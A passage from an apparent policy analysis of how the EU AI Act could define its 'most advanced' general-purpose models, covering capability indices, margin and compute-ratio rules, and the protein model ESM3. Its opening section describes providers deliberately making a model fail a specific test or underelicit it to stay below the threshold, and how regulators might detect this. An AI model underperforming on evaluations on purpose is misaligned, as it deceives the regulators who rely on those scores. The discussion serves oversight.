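Mistakes like the one with R1 are accidental, but a provider close to the threshold may want its model to do badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways a provider can lower its model's score. It can make the model itself weaker, either in general or only on the test where a poor result would lower the overall score the most. Or it can leave the model unchanged and run the test badly, for example with unhelpful instructions or poor tools. The experts call this second method underelicitation, because the test does not bring out what the model can do.

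Weakening a model in general is hardly an abuse, since a model that really can do less may belong outside the upper tier. Training it to fail one particular test is different, because the underlying ability may remain. The experts' ban on training on the test questions applies whether the aim is to raise the score or to lower it. They expect regulators to discover violations through statistical analysis or from whistleblowers. A statistical check might compare the model's scores on the official questions with its scores on new ones of the same difficulty. A model that does much worse on the official questions has probably learned to fail them.

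To correct for badly run tests, the experts propose using the regulator's result when it is substantially better than the provider's. If a provider reports 70% and the regulator gets 82% by following the provider's description, the score is 82%.

Repeating a provider's tests as described works well against a provider that misreports its methods, but not against one that honestly reports poor methods. If a provider reports using a token limit that cuts off most of its model's answers, a regulator that follows the description will get the same low score, as would have happened with R1. The experts' detailed procedure would largely prevent this in question-and-answer tests, but they acknowledge that underelicitation may be easier in tests where the model works with tools, because the provider has more choices to make. The regulator should therefore be free to use better methods than the provider's,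 as long as it would accept the same methods for the models that set the line.

The proposed rule also lets the regulator correct only scores that are too low. That makes sense for a candidate whose provider wants to stay out of the upper tier, but for a model that sets the line, the danger is a score that is too high. If its developer publishes 95 and the regulator gets 88 under standard conditions, the regulator's lower result should prevail, and a candidate with 90 should have to match 88.

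Article 3(64) supports correcting a candidate model's low score because it does not require the candidate's capabilities to be "recorded". A provider therefore cannot keep its model out of the upper tier by making sure that no good result exists. If the AI Office gets the model to perform better, the new result is evidence of a capability the model already had.

Many providers will notify the Commission before training ends, when the AI Office has no finished model to test. A provider that wants to stay out of the upper tier can then submit a pessimistic forecast, and the AI Office can check the calculation but not whether the forecast is accurate. If the finished model does much better than forecast, the Commission will find out only if the provider notifies it again or the AI Office tests the model.

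## How many models can be among the most advanced at once

Even with a reliable score for every model, the Commission would have to decide where the group of "most advanced" models ends. The plural "models" and the word "match" in Article 3(64) suggest that the legislators expected several models to qualify at once, but neither is conclusive. Laws often use the plural for a class that may have only one member, and "match" would make sense even if there were a single leader, because another model could tie with it.

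The group can't be very large either. If it included half of all models, "most advanced" would mean little more than "above average", which is an even weaker standard than the one the negotiators dropped in 2023. Between these extremes, the text allows almost any size. At least five rules could settle it. The group could consist of:

- only the single best model;
- every model that is statistically level with the best one;
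- every model within a fixed number of points of the best one;
- every model that matches what the best one could do a set number of months ago;
- every model whose training took at least a set fraction of the computation in the largest training run.

### A common scale

Measuring how much the rules differ requires a ranking that covers many models and still separates the leaders. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, comes closest. It combines 41 benchmarks and doesn't require every model to take every test, unlike the method in the expert paper written for the Joint Research Centre.

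The index gives each model a capability, C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.2, a model 5 points above the difficulty should score 73%, one 20 points above 98%, and one 25 points above 99%. A benchmark is saturated once the leading models are that far above its difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. This lets it compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take.

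Only differences between scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It warns that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

Epoch AI's full table uses data from 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra came out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 162.5. Only six of the 31 models within 10 points of the leader set a record on release, so a list of record-holders would leave out most of the models near the top. Claude Opus 5, for example, was third, less than a point behind Fable 5, but it never held the record because Fable 5 came out first.

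### What the rules would have meant in September 2026

The next table applies most of the rules to Epoch AI's data.

| Rule | Line on the index | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best model | 162.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% interval overlaps the leader's | No single line | 11 | 4 |
| Within 2 points of the leader | 160.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Within 5 points | 157.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Within 10 points | 152.5 | 31 | 8 |
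| Matches the best score of four months earlier | 161.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Matches the best score of six months earlier | 156.2 | 13 | 5 |

These counts include every product as a separate model. Under the Guidelines, models from the same pre-training run count as one, so the legal number may be lower. For example, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on the same day, may count as one model.

Counting only the best model would be easy and would take the superlative literally, but it would ignore the plural, and the leader changes often. On Epoch AI's table, the lead passed to a new model 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, nine of them to a different company, and the median leader kept it for 48 days. Such frequent changes are recent. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The shortest lead came in September 2026. According to Epoch AI's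 *Models* page, an Anthropic model released on 1 September scores 164, and an OpenAI model released two days later scores 166. If only the best model counts, a provider's legal status can depend on whether a rival released a better one that week.

Including every model statistically level with the leader has a better legal basis. A provider that contests its classification has to prove that its model falls short, and a difference smaller than the measurement error can't prove that. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each score, and Claude Fable 5's runs from 159.3 to 165.8.

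The number of models that are "statistically level" with Fable 5 depends on how the term is defined. Four models, including Fable 5 itself, have scores inside Fable 5's interval, but 11 have intervals that overlap with it. A test that combines the uncertainty of both scores would put seven models level if the errors were independent, but they are not fully independent because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together.

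This rule can also put a weaker model in the group and leave a stronger one out. GPT-5.3 Codex scores 156.2 and overlaps with the leader, while GPT-5.4 scores 156.5 and does not, because Epoch AI has measured GPT-5.4 more precisely. The rule would at least give providers a reason to supply more test results, but better testing would gradually shrink the group even if no model changed.

A fixed margin avoids this problem and is easier for providers to understand. The number of points is arbitrary, though, and strongly affects which companies have models in the group. A 5-point margin includes only models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while a 10-point margin adds models from Google, Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot).

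A margin of 2 points is too narrow for this index, because scores shift when Epoch AI adds new results and re-estimates every score. On 1 September, GPT-5.2 was 0.25 points ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By late November, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page put the two at 155 and 153, although both models were about a year old. A margin of 5 points is safer but still leaves some very close cases. Moonshot's Kimi K3 falls outside it by 0.15 points, and the interval around its score is about 5 points wide.

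A single release can also remove many models from the group. When the top score rose to 166 in early September, the cutoff for being within 10 points of it rose to about 156, and the group shrank from 31 models to roughly 17. By late November the top score was 173, so only a few of the original 31 could still have been within 10 points.

### Measuring the gap in months

A margin in months is easier to justify than one in points, because it has a meaning outside the index. If the Commission counts on society adapting to more capable models, it could say how long it expects that to take. A model would then leave the group once it was less capable than the leading model had been, say, four months earlier.

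A margin in points and a margin in months are roughly interchangeable while progress is steady. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a margin of 5 points corresponds to a little over four months. If the rate of progress doubled, a four-month rule would admit models almost 10 points behind the leader, whereas if progress stopped, the rule would admit only models that equal the leader.

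Real progress comes in jumps, however. On 1 May 2026 the best model was GPT-5.5 Pro, with a score of 161.7, and the record rose by less than a point over the next four months. A strict four-month rule therefore leaves only two models in the group on 1 September, and Claude Opus 5 falls about 0.1 points short. If the Commission used the average trend instead, the cutoff would be about 157.8 and seven models would qualify.

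Under the six-month rule, 13 models count as most advanced on 1 September. Six of them would have dropped out within a week, even without any new release. GPT-5.4 Pro had set a new record on 5 March, and once that record was six months old, the qualifying score would have risen from 156.2 to 158.6.

The choice of four or six months also affects open-weight models. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best of them have been four months and 8 points behind closed models on average. A four-month rule would put them right at the cutoff, while a 5-point margin would usually exclude them. The two averages don't match well, since gaining 8 points takes almost seven months at 14 points a year.

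The lag also depends on which benchmarks are used. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are about four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. A six-month rule would therefore include most leading open models if the regulator used public benchmarks, and exclude them if it used private ones.

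### A fraction of the largest training run

The Commission could avoid benchmarks by comparing training computation. For example, it could count every model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run. If the largest run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise automatically when someone trained a model with more computation. Providers would also know how much computation their own model would use before training starts.

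Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, call this a "frontier-connected" threshold. They forecast how many models it would cover and compare the result with fixed thresholds. Their method has four steps:

1. Project the total computation for AI worldwide. They use a growth rate of about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, in which the lower one has three times the weight.
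2. Set aside a share for training models that developers will release: 40% in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Divide this share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90% of the training computation.
4. Count the models above each threshold, and repeat the calculation with different assumptions to get a range.

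| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

The number of models that cross a fixed threshold grows faster each year, while the number close to the largest training run stays fairly stable. That stability is the main reason a regulator with limited staff might prefer a relative rule. Kumar and Manning's forecast relies on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which omits many smaller ones, so their medians are probably too low. They also note that the Act would not cover some of the models they count, such as those available only in China.

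The greater problem is that Article 3(64) compares capabilities, and computation is a poor measure of small differences in capability. In Epoch AI's data to June 2026, xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.1 on the index and used an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 149.7 and used 9.7 × 10^24, about a fiftieth as much. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but even a large error would not bring the two amounts of computation within a factor of ten. The ratio rule would therefore include Grok 4 but exclude DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores higher.

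Part of the explanation is that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is nine months newer, and training methods improve. Work after the main training run also matters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) says this work can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would, enough to cancel out a tenfold difference in training computation. The paper recommends using computation as a first filter and capability tests to decide what happens next. On that view, a ratio would be a good way to keep the Act's compute presumption up to date, but not a good definition of "most advanced".

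Outsiders also can't currently apply the rule. Epoch AI's table has no computation figure for most recent closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. A commenter from Epoch AI called such data "much more limited" for closed models in the discussion below *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The Commission could run the comparison because it gets estimates from providers that notify it, but a company near the cutoff could not check the result.

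### How many models enter the upper tier

The upper tier can hold many more models than are at the frontier on any one day, because the Commission compares models at notification and overtaken models have no clear way out of the tier. If a model counts as one of the most advanced when it is within 5 points of the leader, eight models qualified on 1 September 2026. But 24 models from five companies had been within 5 points of the leader when they came out over the previous 12 months, judging by their scores in the September table. If all 24 had entered the upper tier, it would have held three times as many models as the frontier.

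Models can fall behind quickly. GPT-5.2 ranked second of 151 models when OpenAI released it in December 2025, and 44th of 242 by late November 2026. Its score was then 18 points below the leader's, so it would fail every test in the table above.

The compute presumption covers even more models. Kumar and Manning, citing Epoch AI, report that about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations as of April 2025. Epoch AI's own list, which includes GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, has 33. Epoch AI does not appear to have published a later count, but the number must have grown since.

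On 24 April 2025, the date of Kumar and Manning's paper, Epoch AI's index had four models within 5 points of the leader and 12 within 10. The presumption covered about seven times as many models as the narrower margin and more than twice as many as the wider one. It also missed some of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which was within 10 points of the leader. Epoch AI estimates that the updated version of May 2025 took only 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the presumption's threshold.

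If the Commission adopted a margin of 5 or even 10 points, many providers above the compute threshold would have a good argument that their models are not among the most advanced. This gives the Commission a practical reason to choose a wide margin, or to raise the threshold first, as several governments want.

### One frontier or several

All of these rules assume that one ranking can identify the leaders. Rankings meant to measure general ability mostly agree on which companies are ahead, but not always on the order. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its general index, while Epoch AI's top two models were 2 points apart.

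Specialised tests can rank models quite differently. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark has 50 professional tax assignments, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 comes first with 10.8%. GPT-6 Astra is sixth with 4.8%, behind models from Meta and xAI. Surge AI sells services to AI developers, and 50 assignments are too few to separate models with similar scores. But Astra's score is less than half of Sonnet's, so a regulator that ranked models by their tax work would probably not put Astra first.

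Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. The cybersecurity index uses many tests that the general index does not, and it includes models that have no general score. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong analysis, rebuilds the general index with four scales instead of one.

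Which models belong to the group depends on whether there is one ranking or several. Suppose there are only two fields, and a model qualifies if it is within 5 points of the leader.

| Model | Biology | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 70 | 81 |
| B | 70 | 92 | 81 |
| C | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| D | 50 | 90 | 70 |

With the average, the line is at 77, and A, B and C qualify. If the Commission looks at each field separately, the line is at 87 in both. A then qualifies in biology, and B and D qualify in programming, but C does not qualify even though it has the highest average. Presumably nobody wants that result, so a regulator that looked at separate fields would probably keep the general ranking as well. All four models would then be among the most advanced.

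The group can grow with every field the Commission adds. If the Commission used three fields and found eight leading models in each, the total would be between eight and 24, depending on how many models lead in more than one field. Someone would also have to choose the fields. Because the law is about large-scale harm, it makes sense to include cybersecurity, biology and persuasion, but not tax work.

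The wording suggests a single ranking, since "most advanced" describes the models rather than their capabilities, and under Recital 111 the benchmarks should predict generality as well as risk. The purpose of the upper tier supports separate rankings for different capabilities, because an attacker who wants to break into a power grid only needs a model that is good at hacking. A court could reconcile the two by using a general ranking for Article 3(64) and leaving the Commission to designate specialist models individually. This would only work for specialist models that still qualify as general-purpose.

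### A protein model as a test case

ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user gives the model part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and it fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that upper-tier duties should apply to ESM3, but conclude that the current rules don't cover it.

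They first assess the danger by dividing a biological attack into seven steps, from the first intention to the release of the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier, including design and weaponisation, but admit that the ratings are subjective and that no experiment has confirmed them. Researchers disagree about whether such tools add much to the real-world risk, since an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory.

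The legal obstacle for ESM3 is the generality requirement in Article 3(63). The model can predict a protein's structure, annotate its function and generate new sequences, but all of these tasks concern proteins. Qureshi and colleagues find some support for treating it as general in Recital 98, which counts models with at least a billion parameters as general if developers trained them on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale. But ESM3 fails the Guidelines' language criterion because it works with proteins rather than human language, and the Guidelines give models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside the definition.

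Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3 was trained with 1.07 × 10^24 operations, which would meet the Guidelines' other criterion of more than 10^23. That figure is probably a mistake. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training data. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they mention, this gives only about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, much better. The smallest version, which anyone can download, may therefore fail both of the Commission's criteria. The largest, which users can reach only through a filtered service, fails only the criterion about language.

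Qureshi and colleagues think the easiest short-term solution is for the Commission to interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3 individually. They would prefer that it also revise the Guidelines, either by dropping the language criterion or by accepting models that do many different tasks within one field, though the chess program would still be excluded.

Even then, the Commission would have to find that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Most tests in a general index would be useless for this, because ESM3 doesn't understand human language. The Commission could compare it with other models only in biology, so designating it for its capabilities would in practice require interpreting "most advanced" field by field. Qureshi and colleagues show that ESM3 might help an attacker, which is evidence of risk, but they don't make that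 comparison, so their work doesn't show how its abilities rank against those of the leading general models.

If the Commission accepted ESM3 as one of the most advanced models in biology, other models would be measured partly against its abilities. Any general-purpose model that designed proteins equally well would have high-impact capabilities, whatever its general ranking. Qureshi and colleagues think the same gap may affect three other protein models, AlphaFold, RFdiffusion and ProtGPT2, so the most advanced group could soon include several specialized models.

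They also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take time because Parliament and the Council would have to agree, but the Commission could then regulate ESM3 for its capabilities in biology without adding it to the models that set the standard for everyone else.
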